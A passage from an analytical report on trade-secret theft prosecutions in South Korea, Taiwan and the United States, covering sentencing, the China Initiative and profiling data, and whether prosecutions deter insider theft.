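A rival's use of the secrets better explains the Korean prison terms. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing its process, and in 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. Lost sales are hard to attribute to one leak, because CXMT also had ample money and might have mass-produced the chips later without it. But if an American judge accepted anything close to that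 figure as the loss, the sentencing guidelines would recommend more than 15 years before any credit for cooperation, so Kim and Jeon might well have received sentences at least as long in California.

The Taiwanese judges based Chen's ten-year sentence largely on the risk to TSMC and the national economy, and on the number of offences. How the secrets were used and what TSMC lost do not explain its length. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than the Japanese group. In the United States, a lawyer would have argued that the actual loss was close to zero. Chen had also recruited serving employees over nearly two years, which none of the main American defendants did.

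The SK Hynix employee, an insider who took files to help find work in China, resembles those Americans more closely. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence, the same length that American judges gave Levandowski and Hao Zhang. One case is not enough to be sure, but it suggests that much of the gap in sentences comes from comparing employees who acted alone with organised operations.

### Acquittals and suspended sentences

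Few South Korean prosecutions under the Industrial Technology Protection Act used to end like Kim's. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby that wanted tougher sentences, publicised the court figures for 2021.

| First-instance outcome, 2021 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | 20 | 61% |
| Suspended sentence | 9 | 27% |
| Prison | 2 | 6% |
| Fine | 2 | 6% |

A 61% acquittal rate is far higher than American federal prosecutors are used to. With only 33 cases, though, the shares could change a lot from year to year, and the figures predate tougher sentencing guidelines that took effect in 2024. Appeals courts have recently been strict in some lesser-known cases too. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld a prison sentence for a researcher who gave wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company after missing a promotion, and increased his accomplices' terms, according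 to Seoul Shinmun's *승진 탈락하자 반도체 핵심기술 중국에 넘긴 연구원 항소심서 ‘실형’*. But even in Kim's case, several accomplices received suspended sentences.

Long terms are rare in Taiwan as well. Figures from the law firm TIPLO show that, of 1,960 defendants in criminal appeals from 2016 to 2025, the intellectual property court acquitted 575 and sentenced 1,062, only eight of them to more than three years. The figures cover all intellectual property crime, including counterfeit goods and pirated films, so they understate how severely the court treats trade secret theft.

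Individual judgments under the ordinary Trade Secrets Act are a fairer comparison, and their sentences are mild. In the Taoyuan District Court's *臺灣桃園地方法院刑事判決 109年度智訴字第2號*, defendants who had taken secrets for use abroad received suspended sentences of 12 to 16 months. The Hsinchu District Court's *臺灣新竹地方法院刑事判決 110年度智訴字第1號* sentenced an engineer to a year in prison and fined his employer NT$5 million.

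Eighteen months before it sentenced Chen Li-ming, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court was lenient in *智慧財產及商業法院刑事判決 113年度刑營訴字第14號*. A project manager had copied his employer's battery-material formulas because he thought they would be useful later in his career. He pleaded guilty and received eight months, suspended for three years.

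## The China Initiative's failed cases and the charge of profiling

Most defendants in Taiwan and South Korea were citizens of those countries, so ethnic profiling was hardly an issue there. In the United States, most people accused of stealing secrets for China have been of Chinese descent, many of them American citizens. The dispute over whether prosecutors treated them fairly centres on the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022.

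### From trade secrets to grant forms

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 and announced the charges against Fujian Jinhua and UMC the same day. Its stated aim was to prioritise cases of trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Its goals also included a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as university and laboratory researchers who might pass technology to China.

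The best account of what prosecutors then charged is a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. According to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, the reporters Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao drew on Justice Department announcements, court records and interviews. They found 77 cases, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had not told a university or funding agency about a job or grant in China. Research integrity cases made up about half of the new cases in 2020.

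The reporters counted 148 individual defendants, 130 of them (88%) of Chinese heritage. Critics often quote the fact that only about a quarter had been convicted, but 95 defendants still faced charges, and 71 of those were abroad or could not be found. Among the 53 whose cases had ended, roughly 70% had been convicted, still well below the rate of about 91% for federal defendants generally.

All these rates depend on which cases count as part of the programme, and the department never defined what counts. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its online list.

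The China Initiative spent a surprising amount of effort on universities for a programme about stolen technology. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found that only 3% of cases under the 1996 act alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. Professors build careers by publishing, so they have few secrets to steal. *Academic Economic Espionage?* (Rowe, 2023) suggests that the academic prosecutions may be one sign of a shift towards treating university research as property.

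### Where four prosecutions broke

Xiaoxing Xi's case came before the initiative and is the closest of the four to a trade-secret case. FBI agents arrested Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, in May 2015. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of wire fraud, accusing him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making thin superconducting films. He had promised the device's owner to keep the design confidential. After the arrest, experts, including one of the device's inventors, examined the drawings he had sent and said they did not show the pocket heater. Prosecutors dropped the case that September.

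The three later cases were about paperwork. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had NASA funding, and a 2011 law bars NASA from paying for work with China or Chinese universities. Prosecutors alleged that Hu had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jurors could not agree on a verdict.

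In September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan granted Hu a judgment of acquittal on every count, because the government had not shown that he meant to deceive NASA. The university's guidance on the restriction had been confusing, and NASA had received the research it paid for. The government also failed to prove the required state of mind on Ding's espionage counts. The China Project says that Hu was acquitted at a second trial, but there was only one trial.

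Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied nanoengineered materials and heat transfer, the sort of research that leads to energy-saving technology, according to The Wire China. Agents arrested him in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose Chinese ties and funding when he applied for an Energy Department grant. A false statement to the government is a crime only if it could have influenced a decision. Energy Department officials told prosecutors that applicants did not have to disclose those ties at the time, and that knowing about them would not have changed the decision. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022. A month later, Chen said, "I know I will never be the same Gang Chen again," according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

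Prosecutors charged Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2019 with concealing a post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him in April 2022 on four of eight counts, three of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Judge Julie Robinson threw out the fraud convictions that September. She thought Tao had been deceptive, but fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the federal agencies funding his work had received the research they paid for. The remaining conviction was for a false statement on a form he gave the university. A divided appeals court reversed it in July 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that the form could have affected any federal funding decision.

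If Tao hid a second job, his employer had grounds for complaint, as Google did with Ding. But prosecutors were wrong to treat the omission as federal fraud without first establishing what the funding agencies had lost.

Some disclosure cases succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme and hiding the income from it. Prosecutors had a recorded interview and a Chinese bank account, which were much stronger evidence of deceit than an omission on a form.

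Trade-secret prosecutions in the same years were more successful. Prosecutors won economic espionage convictions against Hao Zhang and Xiaorong You, and Xiaolang Zhang admitted theft. But a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, and a jury acquitted Haoyang Yu on 20 of 21 counts, as Razdan reported for the South China Morning Post. The trade-secret cases usually began with an employer that had lost files and could show what they were, while the supposed victims in the disclosure cases sometimes didn't think they had lost anything.

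### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the National Security Division, announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that the department's actions had been "driven by genuine national security concerns". But he said that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped to create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to China-related conduct, or saw people with ties to China differently. He also cited fear among scientists, and the danger that people, including those in communities Beijing targets, would stop trusting the department.

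A broader Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, replaced the programme (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). In practice, the change mainly affected academics. Olsen's division would supervise their cases and assess the evidence of intent and materiality, and whether there was any link to national or economic security. Those tests would have exposed the weaknesses in the cases against Hu, Chen and Tao, but Tao's trial still began the following month.

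Senator Chuck Grassley objected within a week. In a letter to Olsen, he wrote that China was undoubtedly the top source of espionage investigations and that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (Grassley, 2022).

After the speech, Olsen said that his review had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). His finding deserves some weight because he could see files that outside researchers cannot. But the review took about three months, and he described it as forward-looking, concerned mainly with whether the programme still suited the department's priorities. A proper test for bias would have compared the China cases with similar ones that prosecutors brought or declined, and nothing in the speech suggests that anyone did this.

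### Two counts of defendants by ethnicity

Outside researchers have had to work from court records, which seldom give a defendant's race. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer, classified defendants by name in a study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Several people checked each name. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021), a study by two economists, used the same approach on a larger sample that added cases from press releases.

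| | Kim | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996–2020 | November 1996–June 2021 |
| Sample | 276 people in 190 cases | 384 people and 35 companies in 253 cases |
| Groups compared | Chinese names and Western names | Chinese names and all other defendants |
| Cases that failed | 25% and 11% | 30.3% and 18.1% |
| Probation only, if convicted | 20% and 49% | 22% and 46% |
| Average sentence | 27 and 12 months | 37.1 and 24.7 months |

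The two sets of average prison sentences are closer than they look. Fang and Li averaged only the prison terms, while Kim seems to have counted probation as zero months. Counting probation that way brings Fang and Li's averages to about 29 and 13 months, close to Kim's.

Both studies cover only people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, so none of the four professors is in them. The collapse of the disclosure cases therefore can't explain the gap in failed cases. Most of the data also come from before 2018, so if there was a problem with these prosecutions, it began before the China Initiative. Kim found somewhat higher failure rates under the first Trump administration, but the differences were generally not statistically significant.

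Kim's most quoted claim is that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused, but his test for possible innocence was loose. A defendant met it if a jury acquitted, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if the only conviction was for something like lying to the FBI. He acknowledges that guilty people can fall into any of these groups, for instance when a judge excludes the key evidence.

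Kim probably also counted some foreign nationals as Asian Americans. Kim presumed that defendants were citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, which made 51% of those with Chinese names American. Fang and Li read further into the court files and found that only 36% were. But even among citizens alone, they found that Chinese Americans were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to have their cases dismissed or to be acquitted.

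Kim also found differences in how the government treated people before trial. Of defendants with Western names, 62% received a summons instead of being arrested, compared with 22% of those with Chinese names. Judges denied bail to 8.2% of defendants with Chinese names and 1.6% of those with Western names, but these percentages probably represent only about seven people and two people. The department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names, so anyone who relied on them would overestimate the share of trade secret defendants with Chinese names.

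Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. He was presumably Hai Lin, whom prosecutors accused of stealing software from the telecoms company Lucent and who disappeared in 2004. Kim coded the man who fled as guilty. But Fang and Li note that prosecutors dropped the charges against Lin's two co-defendants a year after he left, so his guilt is not obvious. Fang and Li also describe Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee who stayed in China for years after her 2008 indictment. She returned in 2013, after border officials in South Korea detained her, and a jury acquitted her on every count.

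The sentencing gap is the hardest finding to interpret because neither study could control for the value of what each defendant took, and people who stole for Chinese companies may have taken more valuable secrets. Fang and Li found that the gap remained when they excluded everyone charged with economic espionage, but that does not rule out a difference in value. *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know—About Economic Espionage and Being 'Chinese'* (Lewis, 2021), a law professor's commentary on Kim's data, similarly points out how much remains unknown.

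### Does the case mix follow the threat?

The department's main reply to the charge of profiling is that it prosecutes so many people with links to China because the threat comes from China. In 2020 it said that about 60% of all its trade secret theft cases had at least some link to China, in addition to the 80% of economic espionage cases that Grassley cited.

Those figures describe the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they are not independent evidence of where the threat lies. The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 16% before 2009 to more than half afterwards, which could reflect more theft, more investigation or both.

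Still, the reply somewhat weakens the simplest version of the charge. In Fang and Li's data, 75% of defendants accused of helping China had Chinese names, compared with 10% of those accused of helping an American beneficiary. Companies in China tend to recruit people who speak Chinese and have contacts there, so any programme targeting theft for China would mostly charge people of Chinese descent, even if its prosecutors were fair. The 88% in MIT Technology Review's database is therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly as the database includes hackers and officials who live in China.

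Fang and Li tried to get round the problem by looking at results instead of at who was charged. In their model, borrowed from research on police searches of cars, a prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and pays a cost *t* for every case. If a suspect has probability *p* of being guilty and courts always get it right, the expected gain from charging is:

*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(−*t*) = *p* − *t*

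So it is worth charging anyone for whom *p* is greater than *t*. When people in a group are charged more often, potential thieves in that group steal less, until *p* equals *t*. The conviction rate for each group then shows the prosecutor's *t* for that group. A lower conviction rate for Chinese defendants means prosecutors set a lower bar for charging them.

Among defendants whose cases had closed, prosecutors lost or dropped the cases of 30 of the 99 with Chinese names and 39 of the 215 others. A simple calculation from those counts gives a gap of 12 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 23. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is very uncertain. Fang and Li found no significant difference before 2012 and a larger difference afterwards, significant only at the 10% level.

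The result depends on the model, because average conviction rates can differ between groups even if prosecutors apply the same standard to both. Suppose they charge everyone with at least a 70% chance of conviction. If one group contains many people facing overwhelming evidence and the other contains mostly borderline suspects, the first group will have a higher conviction rate without any prejudice. Fang and Li therefore repeated the test on "marginal" cases, such as those in which some defendants were convicted and others were not, and still found a gap of about 12 points. But their broadest definition also counts anyone who received only probation as marginal. Convicted Chinese defendants got probation less often, so this definition leaves out more of them and raises the dismissal rate among those who remain. Most of the results held under narrower definitions, with smaller samples.

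A more serious problem is that the model treats every conviction as equally valuable. If the department cared more about stopping theft for China, as it openly did after 2018, its prosecutors might have accepted weaker China cases without disliking Chinese people. Evidence and witnesses in China are also hard to get. The best test would compare defendants of different ethnicities who were all accused of helping China, but only 17 of them had Western names.

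This distinction would be little comfort to an innocent defendant. Whatever the motive, the data suggest that prosecutors charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence, which is close to the "lower standard" that Olsen called a perception. Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), considered benign causes for the disparities as well as bias. That caution still seems right, because the outcomes are good evidence of a problem with charging decisions but much weaker evidence of its cause.

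### The effect on scientists

A large survey from the summer of 2021 shows how scientists of Chinese descent saw the programme. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona, working with the Committee of 100, questioned almost 2,000 scientists at 83 American research universities. About 51% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. About 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9% of the others.

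The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. The survey had no comparison group, so Lee and Li's survey is the better guide to whether the fear was specific to one group. In both surveys, people who were worried about the programme were probably more likely to answer.

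Because survey answers don't always match behaviour, Xie and colleagues also tracked where scientists worked, using the addresses on their papers. Departures from the United States by scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left moved to China. The pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better-funded Chinese universities must explain some of the increase. But if the prosecutions caused even a modest share of it, the initiative helped send experienced researchers to China, even though it was intended to keep technology out of the country.

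Some officials welcomed some fear. Kim reports that in 2020 Andrew Lelling, whose office in Massachusetts prosecuted Chen, said letters from the National Institutes of Health about researchers' foreign ties had a good effect because "you want a little bit of fear out there". That might be reasonable for an engineer tempted to copy a chip design, but it makes less sense for a professor who isn't sure which box to tick on a form.

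### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to restore the programme. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to set up a similar "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, but the Senate did not take it up. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2025. In a report on its spending bill that summer, the House Appropriations Committee also told the department to re-establish the China Initiative. The instruction does not appear to be in the final spending law, and the department has not announced a revival under the old name.

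The dispute has continued in Congress. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2026, John C. Yang (2026), who heads a civil-rights group, raised both the 2018 programme and the accusations of disloyalty made against Representative Judy Chu and other prominent Chinese Americans.

Reviving the programme's name would matter less than reviving its disclosure cases. Prosecutors never stopped bringing trade-secret cases linked to China, and they charged both Wang and Ding after the programme ended. A new version limited to theft and espionage would mostly do what the department already does. A version that again asked prosecutors to look for suspects in universities would probably produce more cases like Hu's unless it applied Olsen's checks on intent and materiality.

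### The jurors in Ding's trial

Defendants have also alleged profiling in court, where it is very difficult to prove. To have charges dismissed for selective prosecution, a defendant must show that the government spared similar people of another race and acted with a discriminatory purpose. The evidence is mostly in the government's own files, and a defendant must produce some evidence before a judge will order the government to hand them over. Haoyang Yu argued that prosecutors had singled him out because of his ethnicity. Judge William Young refused to throw out his one remaining conviction, Razdan reported.

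Judge Chhabria, who presided over Ding's case, had some sympathy with this kind of complaint. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360, but he let it go ahead. Levandowski's prosecution partly answers that concern because it involved an American company, though it followed another judge's referral. The government may lawfully give priority to a particular country, which was the subject of Chhabria's remark, as long as it doesn't choose defendants by ancestry.

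After the verdict, Ding made the narrower claim that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Each side in a federal trial can strike a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, but the Supreme Court has forbidden strikes based on race since 1986. If the defence shows signs of discrimination, the prosecution must give a race-neutral reason for each disputed strike, and the judge then decides whether that reason is genuine.

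Chhabria rejected the claim on 12 June 2026, finding that prosecutors had given credible, race-neutral reasons, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn such rulings because they depend heavily on how believable the prosecutors seem in person. Chhabria also showed that he was willing to rule against the prosecution when he later acquitted Ding of espionage.

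## Whether the prosecutions deterred anyone

When Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski in August 2020, he said the term had to deter the next engineer who thought of stealing secrets and starting a competing company. He reasoned that a thief may never get caught, and that if home confinement was the worst that could happen, "most of those people will take that risk", Courthouse News reported. The prosecutor, Katherine Wawrzyniak, also wanted deterrence to count heavily, in an industry she considered full of hubris and greed. Alsup also ordered Levandowski to give speeches entitled "Why I Went to Federal Prison", but the pardon kept him out of prison.

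After the jury convicted Ding in January 2026, a Google vice-president thanked the jurors for "sending a clear message", according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. It is unclear whether other engineers have changed their behaviour. Searle (2012), in *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets*, examined the first 12 years of prosecutions under the 1996 act and concluded that the efficiency of making trade-secret theft a crime had yet to be tested. No study since appears to have measured how many insiders the law has deterred.

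### What makes a threat work

In theory, a would-be thief weighs the gain against the likely punishment. Since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century, theorists have asked how certain, severe and quick that punishment is. The punishment can deter only a thief who knows about it. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that people respond to their own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the actual risk.

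Punishment for trade secret theft is slow. Chhabria sentenced Ding more than four years after the first upload, and Xiaolang Zhang was sentenced almost six years after he copied Apple's files. Speed may matter less to deterrence than it seems, though, because some people would rather serve a prison term soon and others would rather put it off.

The first consequences can come much sooner. Nine days after the tip to Google, at least 18 officers entered Ding's home at 6 a.m. with a battering ram and handcuffed him at gunpoint, according to The Wire China. That would frighten most engineers, but presumably few of his colleagues knew about it before prosecutors charged him two months later.

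It is harder to judge whether engineers know that taking trade secrets is a crime. Winston & Strawn's *When to Call the Feds for Trade Secret Theft Investigations* cites a Symantec survey in which 44% of respondents did not think it was a crime to use a competitor's trade secrets. Engineers at Google and Apple are probably better informed, because they sign confidentiality agreements and sit through training. But someone can know that copying files breaks company rules without realising that it can lead to prison.

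Press releases about maximum sentences may deter theft by making the likely punishment look worse than it is. An engineer who read that Ding faced up to 175 years in prison might be more cautious than one who read about the sentence he got.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He relies on five studies he considers convincing.

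Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful reason to pay. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the two-strike group, but the cost of such long prison terms probably far exceeded the benefit.

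The other three studies found no deterrent effect from heavier punishment. Raphael and Ludwig studied longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Lee and McCrary found a tiny drop in offending in Florida at 18, when the adult courts take over, but it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by about five percentage points, but found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

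Nagin thinks the first months of prison deter people and additional months deter them much less. If he is right, Alsup had a good reason to prefer prison to home confinement, but whether he chose 18 months or the 27 that prosecutors wanted probably mattered little for deterrence.

The studies mostly concern street crime and young men, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to engineers. An engineer who spends months planning a start-up has more time to think about a long sentence than a teenager stealing a car, and usually has more to lose. But the potential gain is also much larger. Alsup said that with billions at stake, "good people will do terrible things" (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

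A closer comparison may be insider trading, where a professional also misuses confidential information. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator pays less attention to small trades and concentrates heavier penalties on large ones. The insider exploits this difference and does not always trade less. Raising penalties overall still reduces trading in the model, but it cannot simply replace investigation. The model contains no data about engineers, though an engineer might similarly copy a few pages a week to attract less scrutiny.

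### An expected-penalty example

The expected prison time for a theft is:

chance of detection × chance of a charge if detected × chance of conviction if charged × average months per conviction

If employers detect 30% of thefts and 10% of those lead to charges, then 3% of all thefts lead to charges. Nobody knows the real figures. In a survey Searle cites, almost half of respondents would not report a theft to anyone outside the company, so the share of detected thefts that leads to charges could well be low.

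For the last two inputs, Searle's data give a rough guide. Of 147 defendants charged between 1996 and 2008, 69% were convicted on at least one count, and 37% received prison or house arrest, for an average of 22 months. Spread over everyone convicted, including those who got only probation, that comes to about 12 months each. Using these old averages for a new theft is another assumption. The result is:

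0.30 × 0.10 × 0.69 × 12 = 0.25 months, or about 8 days

The table varies the inputs. Its comparison of prison time with pay is based on the assumption that an engineer would give up $100,000 to avoid a month in prison.

| Assumptions | Expected prison time | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8 days | $25,000 |
| Detection rises to 60% | 15 days | $50,000 |
| Charges follow 50% of detections | 38 days | $124,000 |
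| Conviction rate rises to 91%, the federal average | 10 days | $33,000 |
| Average term rises to 10 years | 76 days | $248,000 |
| Detection 60% and charges 50% | 76 days | $248,000 |

The conviction rate makes the least difference because it is already fairly high. Even if prosecutors won every case, the expected time would be only 11 days.

The last two rows are equal, so a thief who cared only about expected prison time would be indifferent between them. But suppose getting caught also costs an engineer $300,000 in lost pay and legal fees, whether or not charges follow. In the base case that adds an expected $90,000, more than three times the expected cost of prison. The last two rows are then no longer equal, with an expected total of $338,000 for ten-year terms and $428,000 for more detection and more charges. Nagin gives a similar explanation for why certainty matters more, and includes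 the disapproval of family and friends among the consequences of getting caught.

These informal penalties may be lighter for famous engineers. Levandowski had already started another company when Alsup sentenced him. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Fortune that Silicon Valley has "a short memory of prior sins for people who can deliver high value".

The possible gains vary even more than the penalties. Rongshu offered Ding about $14,800 a month, so the base-case cost of $25,000 is less than two months of that salary. Jeon, the former Samsung manager, earned almost $2 million at CXMT, about 80 times the base-case cost. Uber agreed to buy Levandowski's start-up for $680 million. If stolen files had raised the chance of that deal by one percentage point, they would have been worth $6.8 million to the owners, far more than any cost in the table.

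That deal was in stock and never paid out. Google also used arbitration to take back a $120 million bonus and other money. For an engineer that rich, a civil claim was a bigger financial threat than prison.

An engineer weighing a theft should also count only what the files add, since the new employer might have hired him without them. XPeng had apparently already recruited Zhang when he copied Apple's files, so the files may have added little to his pay. If so, even a small expected penalty should have stopped him. Perhaps he thought nobody would notice, or felt that the work was partly his. A longer maximum sentence would do little to change either belief.

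### Later cases at the same companies

Some of the later insiders could have known about an earlier case. The table lists the relevant events that were public at the time. The entries for Wang, Chen, Ghandali and Li are allegations.

| Engineer | Employer | Taking | Already public | Earlier conviction in this group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang and Weibao Wang | Apple | April 2018 | Waymo's settlement with Uber | No |
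| Jizhong Chen | Apple | By January 2019 | Zhang's arrest in July 2018 | No |
| Linwei Ding | Google | May 2022 to May 2023 | Levandowski's sentence and pardon | Yes |
| Samaneh Ghandali | Google | By August 2023, then photographs until December | The same, and Zhang's guilty plea | Yes |
| Liu | Apple | 2024 | Zhang's guilty plea | Yes |
| Xuechen Li | xAI | July 2025 | Zhang's sentence and Ding's indictment | Yes |

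Chen's case gives the most reason to doubt deterrence. He worked on the same secret project as Zhang, whose arrest was national news, and six months after that arrest a colleague saw Chen taking photographs there. There had been no conviction yet, but according to Nagin the risk of arrest should matter more than a conviction.

Ding made his first upload in May 2022, 21 months after Alsup sentenced Levandowski, a former Google engineer. One trade-secrets lawyer called Levandowski's case the most-watched in a long time, so Ding had probably heard of it. But anyone who looked up Levandowski by then would also have learned about his pardon. The pardon undercut what Wawrzyniak had told the court, that there shouldn't be one system of justice for the well-to-do and another for everyone else.

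These cases show that the earlier prosecutions did not deter everyone, but they may still have deterred some people. Google had more than 160,000 employees, and a handful of prosecutions is almost no evidence of how many of them would have taken files without the threat of prison. If the charges against Yeh are true, Taiwan's heavier penalties did not stop everyone either, though they too may have deterred some people.

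It is also too early to judge the effect of Ding's conviction. Ghandali allegedly took her last photographs in December 2023, three months before prosecutors charged Ding, so neither Google case is evidence of whether his conviction deterred anyone. Her indictment came two and a half years after Google detected her activity. At that pace, charges over a theft committed just after Ding's verdict might not come until the middle of 2028, even if Google noticed the theft at once.

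### More cases may mean more enforcement

Prosecutions seem to have increased, though estimates differ. Searle found 95 cases up to 2008, or about 8 a year. The economists Fang and Li found 253 up to June 2021, and subtracting Searle's total leaves about 13 a year after 2008. But Fang and Li also drew on press releases. Subtracting Searle's total from Andrew Chongseh Kim's sample of 190 cases up to 2020 gives about 8 a year, which would mean no increase.

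The Champion, a magazine for criminal defence lawyers, said in 2019 that trade secret prosecutions had crept upward since 2009 while white-collar cases generally declined. Prosecutors charged more than 10,000 white-collar defendants in fiscal year 2011 and only 4,332 in fiscal year 2024, according to Punjab Outlook's *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024*.

Prosecutions can rise even when thefts fall, so the rise does not prove that deterrence failed. Suppose insiders commit 1,000 thefts in a year and prosecutors charge 1% of them, which makes 10 cases. If thefts then fall by 20% to 800 and prosecutors charge 2%, the number of cases rises by 60% to 16.

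Some of the growth probably came from enforcement. *Criminal Trade Secret Prosecutions Under Trump* (2018), by the law firm Perkins Coie, attributed a significant increase to steps the Justice Department took under President Obama. A department that hires more specialists and asks companies to report thefts should expect more cases even if engineers behave as before.

FBI figures have the same weakness. The bureau's director said it had nearly 1,000 open investigations into economic espionage and attempted intellectual property theft, almost all leading back to China, according to *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property* (2021). That number includes hacking and depends on how many agents the FBI assigns and how quickly they close cases. The law behind the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report of the Attorney General FY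 2023* calls for a summary of "efforts, activities, and resources", none of which measures theft.

### Thefts that did not happen

The best reply to the list of repeat cases is that an engineer who thinks about copying a folder and decides against it leaves no record. No one can refute this from court files, but people could make the same argument if the prosecutions had deterred nobody.

Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel wrote that they had seen criminal prosecutions and convictions for trade secret theft have a significant deterrent effect among their clients. They may be right, since people probably pay more attention when the defendant is a former colleague. But this is the impression of a firm that advises companies on such cases, and Chen's case is evidence against deterrence.

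Employers could test the claim better than outsiders. Google and Apple have logs of uploads to personal accounts, and could check whether departing engineers copied less in the months after a well-known conviction. They would have to allow for any changes to their monitoring software, and could compare teams that knew the defendant with teams that did not. Neither company has said publicly that it has done this.

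Prosecutions might also deter theft by making other people more alert. Apparently nobody reported Zhang's visit to Apple's lab while he was on leave, but after his arrest a colleague reported Chen. Two incidents prove very little, and Chen's wide-angle lens was more suspicious than Zhang's visit. Still, if an arrest helps honest engineers recognize theft, it raises the chance of detection, which according to Nagin matters most for deterrence.

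Companies may have tightened their controls for the same reason. Searle's theory predicts the opposite, because credible punishment should let owners of secrets spend less on protecting them. In practice, a company that sees a competitor's chip designs in an indictment is more likely to buy better monitoring software. That would also reduce theft, but more because of the software, and perhaps the publicity, than because of the prison term.

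The value of deterrence depends on how much harm it prevents. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, studied the share prices of listed companies named as victims in federal trade secret prosecutions and found a modest effect. The thefts could still have done harm, since a single set of files is small beside the market value of a company like Google, and investors may not hear of a theft until long after it happened. But the finding makes it harder to justify heavy enforcement by pointing to ruined companies.

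Tyler argues more broadly that deterrence works but is a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches can do as well for less. For trade secrets, those could include exit interviews that explain plainly what departing employees may keep.

### The cost to honest job-changers

Silicon Valley has benefited from engineers taking what they learned at one employer to the next. A legal threat strong enough to deter thieves may also discourage engineers who would take only their skills from changing jobs.

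Png (2012), in *Trade Secrets, Non-Competes, and Mobility of Engineers and Scientists*, scored each American state's trade-secret law from 0 to 1 by how far it favoured employers, then compared changes in the score with how often engineers and scientists changed employers within the state. California's score rose by 0.417 when it adopted a standard trade-secrets statute in 1985. A rise of that size was associated with 0.4% lower mobility among those with postgraduate degrees. Png found no significant effect on those with only a bachelor's degree or on technicians.

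The average fall of 0.4% is small, but the effect on a few people can be severe. Png describes how Intel sued its competitor Broadcom and four engineers in 2000. A California judge let three of them keep working in the same field. The judge considered the fourth, Brad Gunther, "not trustworthy" and barred Broadcom from employing him in any capacity until the trial.

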